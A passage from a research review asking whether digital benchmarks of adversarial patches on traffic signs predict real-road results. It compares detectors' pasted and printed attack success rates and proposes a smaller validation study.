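A limited search found no study from 2026 that drove a production car past altered signs. The tests from that year use standalone networks or simulated cars. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* tested a real "speed limit 35" sign with two RP2 bars stuck on it, photographed from four distances. Four ordinary networks classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the same four designs did so in 12 of 16 when they used the paper's defence. The longest distance was 4.6 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in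 a third of a second. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* tested 12 networks from further away, but its infrared display needs long camera exposures, so it works mainly at dawn or at night.

*Dynamic Deception* examined what a simulated car did after its detector made an error. In several tests, the detector often misidentified the patch on pedestrians' clothing as a stop sign, but the car did not stop. The researchers left the reason to future work. Attack success rates on datasets measure only wrong labels, which do not always lead to wrong manoeuvres.

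### What would validate a benchmark

A benchmark is useful for choosing between attacks or defences if it ranks them as a road test would, even if its percentages are wrong. Researchers could check this by digitally scoring every combination of a set of patches, detectors and signs. They would then print the same patches, film the same signs from a moving car and compare the two rankings. They would need to include patches with low digital scores. Morgulis's group printed only designs that had done well on the television, so their results can't show whether the rejected ones would have failed on the track.

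A limited search found no test of whether results on GTSRB, LISA, MTSD or REAP predict results on real roads. REAP's realism test did not measure how printed patches affect a detector. In printed-sign tests by Pavlitska and colleagues, one pattern that had worked almost perfectly in digital tests never worked when it was printed and put on a wall.

Ma's group tested their false stop signs on seven detectors, both by pasting the signs into COCO photographs and by filming printed copies outdoors at up to 30 metres. This work comes closest to comparing dataset results with outdoor results, although the group does not make the comparison.

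| Detector | Pasted | Printed |
|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 100% | 98% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.9% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 92.8% | 94% |
| YOLO v11 | 84.4% | 81% |
| YOLO v5 | 82.2% | 92% |
| YOLO v4 | 78.6% | 64% |
| DETR | 42.0% | 99% |

The first six detectors rank similarly in the digital and outdoor tests, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Including DETR lowers the correlation to 0.36, because it looked by far the most robust in the digital test but was almost the easiest to fool outdoors. Someone who chose a detector by its digital score would have picked DETR. The comparison covers one attack in good light, but it shows that digital results can be badly misleading for one detector even when they are accurate for most.

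The same paper also compares attacks. One rival method, which kept the word "STOP" in its pictures, fooled detectors in 45.8% of pasted images but never stopped a simulated car in ten runs. The new attack fooled them in 82.7% and stopped the car every time. The two attacks ranked in the same order on the digital test and in the simulator, but the digital test greatly overstated the rival's effect on the car.

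Evidence from other objects is mixed. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) tested DPatch, the attack behind REAP's main results, and a more robust version on five everyday objects. Digital patches lowered the average confidence of YOLO v3 to 0.55 and that of Faster R-CNN to 0.77. When the same patches were printed, the averages were 0.88 and 0.93, and the detectors still found all the objects. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) found that two patch positions worked about equally well in digital images but not equally well in real scenes. In contrast, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches stayed effective after printing.

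Even studies that run both kinds of test may score them differently. *TPatch* (2024) reports that its patches hid objects in 88.4% of simulated cases and created false ones in 91.9%. From a moving vehicle the figures were 100% and 86.4%, so hiding objects became the more successful attack. But the road figures are the highest success rates in any 150 consecutive frames, which makes the attack look more successful, so it is unclear whether the road or the scoring method changed the order.

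Researchers can't feed benchmark images into production cars, but they can compare how attacks rank on research networks and on cars. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the attacks that did best on research networks did not do best on cars. FTE had the highest published success rate on unfamiliar networks (89.8%) but worked in none of its ten combinations, while RP2 had the lowest (18.9%) and worked in one. There were only two successes in total, so the evidence is weak, but it doesn't support the published ranking.

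Expense and time are probably the main reasons nobody has run the full comparison. *PADetBench* uses a simulator because real-world tests are expensive and their conditions are hard to keep equal. Wang's group needed more than two hours per car for three runs past each of 14 signs. They estimate that 30 runs per sign would take at least 10 hours, during which the sunlight would change enough to affect the results. A first validation of REAP could be smaller and skip the production cars. Researchers could use a camera on any car to film a dozen printed patches, strong and weak, on a few types of sign, and run REAP's three public detectors on the video.
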